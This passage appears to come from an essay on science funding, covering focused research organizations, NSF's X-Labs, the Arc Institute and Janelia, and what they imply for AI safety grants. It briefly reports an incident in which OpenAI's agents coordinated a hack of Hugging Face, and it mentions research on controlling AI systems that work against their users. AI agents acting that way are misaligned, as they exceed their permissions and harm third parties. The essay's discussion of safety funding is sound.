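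### What a fair test would compare

The evidence for FROs consists of individual cases without a control group, mostly reported by the organizations themselves or by supporters such as the Federation of American Scientists, which built a database of FRO proposals with Convergent. A good product doesn't show that the FRO was a better use of the money than other funding, or that nobody else would have made something similar. HHMI's evaluators could at least compare papers by similar scientists, but an FRO's main output may be a dataset or a machine whose value appears in the work of other laboratories.

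A fair test would start with a list of bottlenecks that experts had already judged suitable, fund some of them at random, and track both the funded and the unfunded ones. After five and ten years, independent evaluators would check whether a usable tool existed, what it cost per measurement, and how many outside laboratories relied on it. They would also record what the same money had produced elsewhere, through 22 R01s or a contract with an existing institute. Tracking the unfunded problems is essential because some of them would be solved anyway.

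There are too few FROs for a trial to measure their effect reliably. Suppose that researchers would remove 30% of such bottlenecks within ten years without help and 60% with an FRO. A trial would need about 42 funded problems and 42 unfunded ones for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Convergent has launched ten FROs in the US and two in the UK. Until there are many more, funders could compare the teams they choose with the strongest ones they turn down, as the Pioneer Award's evaluators did with its finalists. ARIA could do this with the residency teams it didn't fund, though it would have to allow for having picked the better plans.

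### Governments take up the model

Wu expected ARIA to be the first government programme to fund FROs, but the US National Science Foundation (NSF) has made the larger public commitment. In December 2025, NSF (2025) asked for comments on Tech Labs, a plan to fund full-time teams outside universities to work on problems that ordinary laboratories can't easily solve. In May 2026, NSF announced that it had renamed the programme X-Labs and committed up to $1.5 billion over ten years. By November, it had published five topics, including scientific instruments, quantum systems and AI for physical systems, and its programme page listed no winners.

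X-Labs differ from Convergent's FROs in ways that could affect the results. The X-Labs figures come from Physics World's *National Science Foundation’s X-Labs initiative draws fire as ‘terrible idea’*, and the terms on freedom come from Smith (2026), *NSF Unveils $1.5B X-Labs Program to Accelerate Breakthrough Science, Quantum Innovation*.

| | Convergent's FROs | NSF X-Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | Founders and Convergent, if a donor agrees | Teams, within topics that NSF chooses |
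| Length | Usually about five years | Nine months of planning, then two to three years |
| Money | About $25 million each for two announced in 2023 | $1.5 million for planning, then $10–50 million a year |
| Freedom | Strategy can change, goals can't | Team controls staffing, partners, intellectual property and spending |
| Intended result | Tools, data and methods for general use | Platforms ready for private investment |

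The last row matters most. Convergent tells people with a business idea to start a company, because its model is for work that investors won't fund. NSF wants teams to develop technology until investors will take over. NSF's approach may solve the problem of what happens when public money ends, but it also favours tools that someone can sell over tools that are valuable because they are free.

If each lab that passes the planning stage costs $20 million to $150 million, $1.5 billion would pay for ten to 75 of them. The Federation of American Scientists puts the programme at about 2% of NSF's research budget. The Federation also reports that Pierre Azoulay, who led the HHMI study, has argued in *Science* for scepticism about using government money to scale up independent laboratories. Others worry about accountability because the teams will have wide independence.

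The sharpest dispute is over whether X-Labs takes money from other research. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, told Physics World that X-Labs was a "terrible idea" because it would come at the expense of basic research. van Deelen (2026), in *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by up to 30%*, describes a June memo that cut one unit's $260 million budget by 30%, or $78 million. Unnamed sources suspected that the money was going to X-Labs. The Federation calls this inaccurate and says that the programme uses the budget of NSF's own technology directorate. The suspicion is unproven but understandable. R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund ‘generational breakthrough‘* (2026) reports that new NSF research grants had already fallen from 11,000 in fiscal 2024 to about 8,800 in fiscal 2025.

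Official support extends beyond NSF. The White House's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026) urges federal agencies to support "a new generation of mission-driven research organizations". *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*, from the Washington think tank IFP, proposes 25 independent institutions under four types of award, one of them for focused non-profits that build tools. A separate type makes sense because a team building an instrument needs different terms from an institute doing open-ended basic research.

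### Upkeep and distant goals

After an FRO closes, somebody still has to pay for software repairs, database servers and staff, and the chemical tags that laboratories need. Otherwise, the gap that justified the FRO may open again. Universities still give little credit for maintenance. A spin-out company can take over if the FRO has made the technology cheap enough to sell at a profit, but the company will want to charge for it. Convergent's promise of free research use gives scientists the right to use the technology but doesn't fund its maintenance.

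If upkeep takes a tenth of what a $25 million FRO spent each year over five years, it costs $500,000 a year. An endowment that paid out 4% a year would need $12.5 million to cover that, which is half the original budget. A funder could set aside the money at the start, or ask a public agency to commit to it before the work begins. The Lean FRO especially needs such a plan, because proofs written in Lean are useful only while the software that checks them still runs.

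Setting goals five years ahead is also risky. ARIA cites the Human Genome Project as the kind of coordinated effort that FROs should make possible, but that project took 13 years. Reviewers who require numerical milestones may favour problems they can already see how to solve. Another technique could also make the goal pointless before the FRO finishes. If the chance of this is 10% each year, the chance over five years is 41%.

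Convergent Research fixes the goals to stop teams from drifting into whatever looks interesting, which is a danger in a group of 20 with secure funding. It also spends much of its review of each proposal on exactly how researchers would use the result. A funder could limit the remaining risk by agreeing with the founders, before the work starts, on what findings would mean closing the FRO early and returning the unspent money, because staff whose jobs depend on the FRO are unlikely to suggest closing it halfway through.

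## The Arc Institute and other institutes that employ scientists

The Arc Institute in Palo Alto, California, employs a small group of scientists who choose their own work, like the scientists HHMI supports at universities. In the same building, it also employs technical teams that work toward goals the institute sets, much as an FRO's team works toward a fixed goal. HHMI opened its own research campus, Janelia, 15 years before Arc opened, so Janelia's history is a useful guide to how well Arc might keep its promises.

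### How Arc works

Silvana Konermann, a Stanford biochemist, and Patrick Hsu, a Berkeley bioengineer, founded the Arc Institute in 2021 with Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, according to Stanford University (2021). All three had worked on Fast Grants, and the institute's launch statement cites the Fast Grants survey as a reason for freeing scientists from project-based funding. The founders chose to bet "on people rather than specific project ideas".

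Arc appoints core investigators for renewable eight-year terms and guarantees each a yearly budget for a laboratory of up to 18 people, according to Arc Institute's *Arc's Scientific Community*. The budget covers salaries, staff and experiments, so investigators don't need to apply for grants. They work in Arc's building but may hold faculty posts at Stanford, Berkeley or the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), whose PhD students can join their laboratories. Hani Goodarzi, for example, arranged to move his laboratory to Arc while remaining a professor at UCSF (2023).

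Arc had 14 laboratories by autumn 2025, according to Arc Institute (2025). Core investigators ran nine, university professors in residence ran two, and Science Fellows ran three. Science Fellows start a small laboratory soon after their doctorate, on a five-year term. Arc also supports 17 professors through its Innovation Investigator awards, which pay $1 million over five years. The $200,000 a year in direct costs is slightly less than the average R01 in 2007, but the professors can spend it on whatever research they like.

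Five technology centres support the laboratories, covering cell and tissue models, genome engineering, animal models of disease, large-scale molecular measurement and computing, according to Arc Institute's *The Arc Model*. Arc wants the centres' staff to have long careers there, whereas university laboratories depend on trainees who leave after a few years. Its pay seems to reflect this aim. In 2024, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Arc Research Institute*, the leader of a machine-learning group and the director of molecular measurement technology each earned about $400,000, while three of the core investigators earned between $260,000 and $335,000.

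The Arc Institute says it has more than 400 staff. Even if every core investigator and professor in residence had a full laboratory of 18, the 14 laboratories would hold about 250 people, so more than a third of Arc's staff must work outside them.

### How Arc will decide on renewal

Konermann told The Lancet (2022) that when investigators come up for renewal after eight years, Arc will ask them to describe the most striking effect of their work. This could be a discovery or a technology, and it doesn't have to be a particular paper or appear in a prestigious journal. The first terms should end around 2030, so nobody yet knows how strict Arc will be about renewals.

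Konermann, the executive director, has the final say on funding. She and Hsu are also core investigators, so Arc will have to decide who judges the founders' laboratories. An outside panel like HHMI's would make their renewals more credible. Collison, a donor who is married to Konermann, has no role in running the institute, according to The Lancet.

The table compares Arc's terms with those of the two HHMI arrangements.

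| Feature | Arc core investigator | HHMI investigator | Janelia group leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of work | Arc's building | The scientist's own university | HHMI's campus in Virginia |
| Term | Eight years, renewable | Seven years, renewable | Up to ten years, with a review at five |
| Research money | Arc pays all of it | Roughly $1.3 million a year from HHMI, often with NIH grants as well | HHMI pays all of it |
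| Choice of subject | The investigator's | The investigator's | The group leader's, within the campus's research areas |
| Shared help | Five technology centres | Mainly what the university offers | Campus support teams and instruments |
| After a refused renewal | Not in Arc's published terms | Two years of support | Two years of support, roughly $1.5 million |

Gustavo Manso's model implies that the last row matters a good deal. Besides the two years of support, HHMI's *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options* lets some investigators take a gift of research money to their university. Arc investigators who also hold a faculty post can fall back on it, but it doesn't pay for a laboratory of 18 people.

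Arc's core investigators work three years longer before a decisive review than the HHMI scientists in Azoulay and colleagues' study typically did before their first review. Science Fellows have less time, with a formal check-in after three years, according to an advertisement reposted as SynBioBeta's *Science Fellow* (2025). The HHMI investigators were not yet outperforming their controls at that point, so a strict check-in would probably push new scientists towards safe work.

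### Janelia and its changes of direction

Rubin and O'Shea (2019), in *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia*, explain that HHMI built Janelia because biologists at well-funded universities kept running into technical barriers. In *Building genetic tools in Drosophila research*, Gerald Rubin, who led Janelia, gave the example of physics departments, which wouldn't hire someone who wanted to build a new microscope because they considered optics old physics. He also thought that scientists who depend on renewing their grants become short-sighted.

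According to Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment*, Rubin's models were the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, and Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. Both had internal funding, good shared equipment, limited tenure and small groups whose leaders still did experiments. But he chose them because they had succeeded, and other institutes with the same features may have achieved little.

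Another precedent was the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, where group leaders get five years, almost always followed by a final four. According to Janelia, the limit is meant to make groups compete less and cooperate more, since nearly everyone has to leave after the same number of years, however good their work. In Manso's model, by contrast, the funder rewards late success with higher pay. Under a fixed limit, early failure does a scientist little harm inside the institute, and the reward for success has to come from the next employer.

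Under terms that Rubin and O'Shea set out in 2019, Janelia group leaders who pass the five-year review get five more years and a larger group. At the end of that second term, they can compete for a "transfer ticket", which lets them move to another institution as HHMI investigators. Senior group leaders, about a third of the total, have seven-year terms that HHMI can renew once. Janelia takes no government grants, so its scientists depend on HHMI more than HHMI investigators do.

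That dependence became important in 2026. McMurray (2026) reported in The Transmitter that Janelia was closing two programmes and phasing out rodent research, while starting a project to image the whole brain of a small transparent fish. Scientists with rodent laboratories have about three years to finish and find new posts, and Janelia plans to give each of them another $1 million. The terms are generous for a closure, but Janelia is ending a kind of research regardless of each scientist's record. An HHMI investigator studying mice at a university would not have to move because Janelia had changed its plans.

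Janelia is therefore a warning for Arc, whose guarantee protects investigators if an experiment fails but not necessarily if the institute changes its strategy. It offers much less evidence on whether such institutes produce more breakthroughs, because Rubin and O'Shea were assessing an institution they led. Their account is useful on how the campus works, but measuring its effect on research would require an outside comparison with similar scientists who stayed at universities.

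### The money behind Arc's guarantee

HHMI can fund its commitments from an endowment, but Arc relies on gifts. Donors had pledged more than $650 million when it launched. One of them, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $24 million over eight years as general support, which Arc can spend as it judges best (Good Ventures, *Arc Institute*, 2022).

From 2021 through 2024, Arc reported about $286 million in contributions and spent about $186 million, according to ProPublica. It spent $83 million in 2024 alone and ended the year with net assets of $101 million, some of which may not be cash. If all the contributions came from the original pledges, $364 million of those pledges remained. Together these would cover spending at the 2024 rate until about the middle of 2030. The term of a core investigator who joined in late 2025 runs until 2033, so Arc will have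 to keep raising money to fund the full term.

### What Arc has produced

The Arc Institute lists four early achievements, two of them published in *Nature* and two in *Cell*. The descriptions are Arc's own.

Bridge recombinases are enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA, guided by an RNA molecule. One part of the RNA pairs with the target DNA and another pairs with the DNA to be joined to it, so researchers can choose new sites by changing the RNA sequence. Arc says the system can insert, remove or flip a stretch of DNA. Mario Capecchi's gene targeting instead relied on the cell's own machinery, which rarely put the DNA in the right place. Whether the new enzymes become as important as gene targeting will depend on how often they work in human cells and how often they change the wrong site.

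Evo 2 is an AI model that Arc trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code from more than 128,000 genomes. By learning to predict the next letter in a sequence, the model picks up patterns that evolution has preserved. Researchers can use it to judge whether a mutation breaks one of these patterns or to design new sequences. A designed sequence can fit the patterns and still fail in a living cell, so laboratory tests of the designs are better evidence of how well the model works than its size is.

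The third is State, which predicts how a drug or genetic change will alter the activity of a cell's genes. The last is a small molecule that mimics the effects of living at high altitude and might help treat cancer, diabetes and diseases of the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy.

Arc's model has had little time to produce these results. The bridge RNA work appeared in *Nature* in 2024, less than three years after the launch, and Hsu already specialised in molecular tools. Because the HHMI investigators took longer than that to outperform their peers, Arc's early successes probably owe a good deal to ideas and skills that its scientists brought with them. The institute's money and staff may have helped them finish sooner.

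### The virtual cell

State is the first product of Arc's Virtual Cell Initiative, one of two institute-wide projects; the other looks for the causes of Alzheimer's disease. The initiative aims to build a model good enough to replace slow laboratory experiments by 2029, according to The Audacious Project's *Arc Institute*. The Audacious Project, a group of donors brought together by the TED conference organisation, is helping to fund the initiative. Arc plans to run more than a billion cell experiments to train the model, and will then test its predictions in its own Alzheimer's research. Non-profit researchers will be able to use the model free, and companies will need a licence.

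This has a defined product and a deadline, so it looks much more like an FRO than an award to a person. It has also changed the purpose of the technology centres. In its launch statement, the Arc Institute expected questions from the core laboratories to be a key inspiration for the centres' work. It now describes the centres as focused on the two initiatives. The investigators can still choose their own subjects, but those whose work has nothing to do with virtual cells or Alzheimer's may get less help from the centres than the original plan implied.

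The 2029 target is ambitious. In January 2026, when Tahoe Therapeutics announced a joint dataset with Arc and Biohub, another Californian research institute, Konermann said that the varied, high-quality data such models need is "still scarce". A good test would be to hold back some experiments, have the model predict their results, and compare its predictions with those of a crude rule, such as assuming that a new drug will have the average effect of all the others. If the model can't beat that rule, it has learned nothing useful about the particular drug. Arc has run an annual competition since 2025 to evaluate models from across the field, but a test by a group without its own model would be more convincing.

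Biohub (2026) has since committed $500 million over five years to a wider effort on virtual cells, which Arc and several other institutes are helping to coordinate. That averages $100 million a year, more than Arc's total spending in 2024. If virtual cells work, it will be hard to tell how much Arc's way of employing scientists contributed.

### What nine investigators can show

Some of Arc's scientists were already eminent when it hired them, so their later success would be weak evidence that its terms work. This is less true of recent recruits. John Pluvinage, the ninth core investigator, came straight from his clinical and postdoctoral training, and Maya Arce opened her laboratory as a Science Fellow soon after her PhD. Their records will be better evidence of whether Arc's terms help people who aren't yet famous, although Arc chose them through a selective search too.

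Arc also has only nine core investigators. Suppose their output varied as much as that of the scientists in the HHMI study, and that evaluators found nine well-matched controls. The comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if one group published nearly four times as many top 1% papers as the other. Even with unlimited controls, the ratio would have to be about two and a half.

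Four impressive results also don't show that the money was well spent. The $186 million that Arc spent through 2024 would have covered the direct costs of about 165 five-year R01s at the 2007 average, or fewer at today's prices. Judging by the random collections of R01s in the Pioneer Award evaluation, 165 grants might yield around 1,000 papers within a few years, with about two dozen cited more than 55 times. Arc's full list of publications might well beat that, and much of its early spending went on setting up an institute, which should bring benefits for longer than a grant does.

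Arc could learn more from its awards to university professors. It chose seven Innovation Investigators in 2025. If it chose seven each year by lottery from 14 finalists, five years of awards would produce 35 winners and 35 controls, about enough to detect a gain as large as the HHMI study's 97%. The two groups would be easier to compare because everyone would work in ordinary university departments. But an award of $200,000 a year would probably have a smaller effect than full support, and the trial could not show what scientists gain from moving into Arc's building.

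## How far the findings apply to AI safety grants

The Arc Institute promises its core investigators eight years of funding. In AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, the longest term stated in recent calls from five prominent funders is three years. If long, forgiving terms produced HHMI's results, these funders may be missing breakthroughs by asking for results too soon. But the HHMI study followed established biologists, measured their success in citations and found no gain for about four years. Many AI safety applicants are beginners, much of their work isn't aimed at citations, and some people in the field think only a few years remain for useful work.

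### What five funders offer

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gives the most in AI safety grants. Its technical AI safety team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for a fellowship with the team. Its call on AI governance typically offers $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and covers general support for organizations as well as projects (*Request for Proposals*). A programme that trains people and builds the field often gives multi-year support, with an average grant of about $300,000 (UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*).

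The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects. Since 2017 it has made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. The fund is now closing, and EA Funds, the programme that ran it, has set up a successor with a new team. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund's grants will typically be below $150,000.

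The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It expects to give $20–40 million in 2026, including $6–12 million for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. Applicants first need a small "speculation grant", which SFF usually pays within a month of approval. Outside evaluators then consider them for a larger award in a round that takes six to eight months.

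The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, leads the Alignment Project with a coalition of governments, charities and AI companies. The project funds alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The first round awarded £27 million to 60 projects chosen from more than 800 applications, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is an average of £450,000 per project. The institute planned to open another round in summer 2026, but its page *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year.

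Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, closed its latest call for proposals on trustworthy AI in May 2026.

| Funder | What it selects | Size and term | Renewal | Freedom to change course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Projects, and organizations for general support | $100,000 to $2 million a year is common; often one or two years | No general promise | Wide with general support, narrower with project grants |
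| Transformative AI Fund (replacing LTFF) | Early-stage projects by individuals or organizations | Usually under $150,000, rarely over $300,000; no standard term | No general promise, but applications are always open | No published rule |
| SFF | Charities, sponsored projects and some companies | No standard size or term | New application, usually judged by different people | No published rule; results must be open by default |
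| Alignment Project | Projects | £50,000 to £1 million; 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 if the institute pays directly | Extra money possible but not guaranteed | Milestones in the funding agreement |
| Schmidt Sciences | Projects, preferably by several laboratories | Up to $1 million, or $1–5 million and more; one to three years | No general promise | No published rule |

Most of this funding is for projects, on tighter terms than an R01's. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears against milestones. If a team can't finish, the funders may end the grant or ask for part of the money back unless the team has valid reasons (UK AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). In Gustavo Manso's model, the threat of termination pushes people towards known methods. The risk of having to repay money adds to that pressure, though it also protects taxpayers from teams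 that take the money and do little.

The Transformative AI Fund calls its money "tolerant of failure". It expects most grants to return little and a few successes to make up for the rest. This tolerance applies to the portfolio as a whole, but Manso's model depends on a promise to tolerate failure by each scientist, and the fund has made no such promise to any grantee. A fund could accept that 80% of its grants will fail and still refuse every applicant whose last project failed.

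General support comes closest to HHMI's approach, except that it goes to an organization rather than a scientist. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their users (Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*). Redwood has a strong record, as HHMI investigators do, and now has a large budget, but the commitment is much shorter than HHMI's.

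### Beginners and proven scientists

HHMI's investigators had exceptional records before their appointments, whereas the Transformative AI Fund wants to back people who may never have run anything. The fund argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens. NIH's New Innovator Award is a better guide for such people. Its winners' later papers, taken together, were cited no more than those of similar scientists with a first R01. Myers and Tham's survey also found that longer grants encouraged risk mainly among tenured professors.

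Some AI safety grantees resemble HHMI's, so the HHMI evidence applies better to them. The Alignment Project's first group includes the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the theory of incentives to AI systems. It also includes Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. But tenured professors already have secure salaries, so a short grant mostly limits whom they can hire and how long a project they can start.

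Funders know little about beginners, a problem HHMI largely avoids. Short first grants are a way to learn more about them. In a hypothetical example, a funder can pay for 100 researcher-years. One applicant in five is strong and produces one useful result a year. The others each produce one every five years, and nobody can tell in advance who is strong. The funder could support 20 people for five years each, or support 60 people for one year each and then renew ten of them for four more years.

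| Plan | Useful results |
|---|---|
| 20 five-year grants | 36 |
| 60 one-year grants, then ten renewals, all to strong researchers | 62 |
| The same, but only half the renewals go to strong researchers | 46 |
| The same, and the first year's work is worth half as much because everyone plays safe | 35 |

The trial year is valuable if it reveals something about ability, even imperfectly. Its advantage disappears if the coming review makes all grantees choose work that will look good after a few months. In the last row, the funder does slightly worse than with five-year grants even though the review is fairly accurate. A safety funder could reduce the problem by telling new grantees that it will judge their first year as HHMI judged a first term, mainly on whether they had started something uncertain.

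Renewal decisions also affect the people the funder turns down. In the Dutch competition for early-career grants, many applicants who narrowly missed out stopped applying. In AI safety, some rejected applicants would leave the field, and the Transformative AI Fund worries that applicants who can't get money in time will choose a PhD or a secure job instead.

### What citations would miss

A safety funder might not want more top 1% papers, because a highly cited machine-learning paper can make AI systems more powerful without making them safer. Coefficient Giving considered this risk when it invited proposals for AI tools that help with forecasting and reasoning. It decided that the benefits outweighed the risk, given the modest sums and the tools' distance from basic model development (Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*). Azoulay and colleagues counted top papers but had no reason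 to check whether any of them did harm.

Citations also miss useful work. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days. An investigation like that can change what companies and governments do long before anyone cites it. Epoch AI collects data on AI progress, which people mostly look up rather than cite. The Transformative AI Fund expects to leave some grants out of its public database because the work needs privacy, so outsiders couldn't count their results.

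This weakens the evidence more than it weakens the theory. Manso's argument holds for any kind of success that the funder can eventually recognise, but success is harder to recognise when it means that a developer changed its safety procedure or that an accident didn't happen. The Alignment Project asks applicants how others will use their findings. A funder could check after two years whether anyone had used them, and it could ask experts to rate the work without seeing the authors' names. Neither method needs citations, but both are open to the disagreement between experts that affects all peer review.

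### Reviewers' time

Few people in AI safety have time for reviews as thorough as HHMI's. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, tells candidates that they would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. At $300,000 a grant, that is 100 grants, which leaves roughly two working days for each, minus the time spent on applications they reject.

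Applicants therefore learn little from most decisions. In its forecasting and reasoning call, Coefficient Giving said it would usually give no feedback on rejected proposals, though a grant investigator would discuss those that went forward and help develop them. SFF's evaluators must skim every application with a speculation grant but need not assess each one fully. The Alignment Project gives applicants the most help. Shortlisted teams spend four weeks improving their proposals with a "research sponsor", who has no seat on the panel that decides (UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*). Afterwards, grantees typically have monthly calls with their sponsor. A monthly conversation with an expert is more likely than a written critique every few years to show a team in time that its approach is failing.

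People who have run these funds disagree about whether more reviewers would help. A departing manager of LTFF writes in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that a shortage of evaluators' time is not the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. The manager thinks full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work, so they rarely have the conviction to back an overlooked or unfashionable idea. LTFF therefore relied on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organizations. Its successor has chosen a full-time team, partly because another EA Funds programme, on animal welfare, did well after hiring one. No study of AI safety grants compares the two approaches. Full-time grantmakers could keep some contact with the work by visiting laboratories, as Warren Weaver did.

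Most of LTFF's remaining money, about $2.8 million, will go to existing applicants and longtermist projects, largely through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. Evaluators there rank projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. When several donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. A donor who likes unusual ideas can follow one unconventional evaluator without persuading a panel, so unusual projects should have a better chance of funding than they would under a panel vote.

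Person-based funding makes the problem of personal connections worse, because evaluators may know the person they are judging. One reader replied to the announcement that, in a field this small, many recipients will be friends and former colleagues of the people choosing them. This problem and the Canadian results on women's success rates are both reasons to have evaluators look at a description of the work too.

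Longer grants would save reviewers' time. A funder that supports 300 people at a time on one-year grants has to make 300 decisions a year. With three-year grants it would make 100, and could spend three times as long on each.

### When the gains would arrive

On HHMI's schedule, a grant that begins in early 2027 would start to show gains four to five years later, between early 2031 and early 2032. Whether that is too late depends on how soon AI changes the field, and forecasters disagree by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, reported in 2026 that its median expert put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an automated coder much sooner. These are different events, since an AI system could take over the programming at an AI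 company well before any system could do most professional jobs. The earlier event may matter more to a safety researcher, because AI development could speed up from then on.

The table shows how many years of ordinary output a researcher gains or loses under patient terms, depending on when the work stops being useful. It assumes that these terms reduce the researcher's useful output by a fifth for four and a half years, while they try new things, and then raise it by 97%, the HHMI estimate for top papers.

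| Work stops being useful at the start of | Gain or loss from patient terms |
|---|---|
| 2030 | −0.6 |
| 2035 | +2.5 |
| 2040 | +7.3 |

The researcher breaks even in mid-2032, or in mid-2033 with the study's plain estimate of 44%. The early loss is a made-up figure and probably too pessimistic, since the HHMI investigators kept pace with the weighted controls at first. The gain is probably too optimistic, because part of it likely comes from HHMI's choice of people.

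Patient terms lose little if time is short and gain a lot if it is long, so a funder can choose them without being confident that there is plenty of time. If AI could transform the world only in 2030 or 2040, patient terms would be the better choice as long as the chance of 2040 was above about 8%. But people may disagree about how much more a result is worth when few years are left, as well as about the dates. Someone who expects the change by 2030 may think that safety results before then matter far more than later ones. If each was worth ten times as much, the chance of 2040 would have to be about 45%.

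Even a funder who is sure that time is short shouldn't give up on untried methods. In the earlier invented example, trying a new method proved worthwhile within a two-year award. Short timelines do rule out slow exploration, such as a theory that needs five years before anyone can test it.

HHMI's delay may not apply to AI research. Biologists had to hire staff, breed animals and wait for cells to grow, whereas many AI experiments run in hours or days. But a new theory of how AI systems learn could take as long as any biology project, and no study like HHMI's has measured the delay for either AI experiments or AI theory.

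### Computing power and AI agents

Safety researchers also need computing power, which most HHMI investigators didn't need in large amounts. The Alignment Project offers cloud computing and credits for using commercial models. Schmidt Sciences lets applicants request money for computing or time on its own machines, and offers help from software engineers.

These offers make short grants more useful but complicate long ones. A researcher with five years of salary but only one year of computing has to pass a new review every year to keep running experiments, so the secure salary does little to encourage risk. Promising five years of computing is also difficult, because nobody knows what experiments will need in 2031 or what it will cost. A funder could instead promise a yearly sum to spend on either people or computing, which would leave the choice to the researcher, who can see which one is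 holding up the work.

Researchers now use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for part of their work. How much time this saves depends on the tasks that agents can't yet do well. If coding and running experiments take up 60% of a project and agents do them five times faster, the whole project takes 52% as long (0.4 + 0.6 / 5). A gain that used to take four and a half years would then take about 2.3, arriving in spring 2029 instead of mid-2031. Even if agents did that part instantly, the project would take 40% as long, because someone has to choose the question and decide whether to believe the results.

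That is a reason for caution about very long plans, but not about long-term funding. Five-year milestones written in 2026 would describe work that agents might finish in 2028. A researcher with five years of funding and no fixed milestones could move on to the next question, as long as it was close to what they knew, since scientists who switch to distant subjects tend to do worse.

Agents also make it faster to test an idea, so funders can expect evidence sooner. If a trial that took a year now takes three months, a one-year grant leaves time to try an approach, see it fail and start another. Safety grants of the current length would then allow more exploration than before, provided grantees are free to switch approaches. The Alignment Project's milestones make switching harder, as do the well-defined deliverables required by similar calls, such as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling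 AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*.

### Teams that build safety tools

Some safety work needs a team of engineers more than a scientist with ideas, so it could suit a focused research organization (FRO). Verification is the clearest case because the Lean FRO already exists. Programmers can use its proof-checking software to prove that a program has a stated property. If an AI system writes a program and such a proof, a person can rely on the checker without trusting the AI. The proof covers only the property that someone wrote down, so it can show that a program never deletes a file but not that an AI system is honest.

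The case for an FRO is weaker for test suites. Schmidt Sciences says a common reason it rejects proposals is that they offer tools, benchmarks or evaluations without a credible argument for their validity. Engineers can build a large set of tests for deception in AI systems, but nobody yet knows how to show that a system which passes them won't deceive anyone in real use. Because an FRO has a fixed goal, it would commit 20 engineers to an answer before anyone knew whether it was right.

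Many laboratories could use better interpretability software, which helps researchers see how a model reaches its answers, but AI companies have reasons to build their own, and the methods keep changing. If each year there is a 30% chance that a new method makes an FRO's goal pointless, a five-year FRO has only a 17% chance of finishing with a goal that still matters, compared with 49% for a two-year one. Safety FROs would probably have to be shorter than the usual five years, or have a goal that doesn't depend on one method, such as keeping a common set of tools working with each new generation of models.

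AI safety funders have mostly chosen to build lasting organizations instead. Redwood's grant comes to about $35 million a year, seven times the yearly budget of a $25 million FRO. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, and fellows on Coefficient Giving's technical team may help plan new organizations. The LawZero project in the Alignment Project's first round looks more like an FRO because it has one defined product, although LawZero has no closing date. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part of the system tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it. Another part proposes hypotheses and a third checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero also trains the checker to pursue as few goals of its own as possible.

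A lasting organization keeps its staff and can respond to surprises, as Redwood did after the Hugging Face hack. An FRO has to show a finished tool by a fixed date, which makes failure easier to see. The choice between them also depends on who can be hired. The Transformative AI Fund argues that the field is short of organizations because founders are scarce, and that reliable early money would persuade more people to start one. A short residency before the main award, like the one that led to Britain's first FROs, would let a funder find out who can lead a team before it commits $25 million.

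### Short grants, long grants and a mixture

The best argument for short grants is that both the field and its funders change quickly. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes plans to grow in 2026 and prepare for still larger growth in the next two years without becoming too bureaucratic to change direction. Long commitments would make changing direction somewhat harder. LTFF's departing manager similarly says that past commitments make it hard for grantmakers to rethink their views. A funder that in 2022 had committed most of its money for five years would have had little left for problems that became apparent only with the latest AI systems.

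But funders' freedom to change direction is a risk for the people they support. Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications for its forecasting and reasoning call on 7 February 2026. By 25 February it was winding down the fund behind the call, and it told applicants to expect fewer awards than it had announced. LTFF is closing after nine years. Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker in the area, is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Someone with a one-year grant in this field can't be sure that the funder will exist at renewal, let alone forgive a failure. That favours multi-year awards with all the money set aside at the start, which is a more credible promise than an intention to renew. But a funder that switches to such awards all at once has to make far fewer of them for a few years, as NIH's lump-sum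 payments show.

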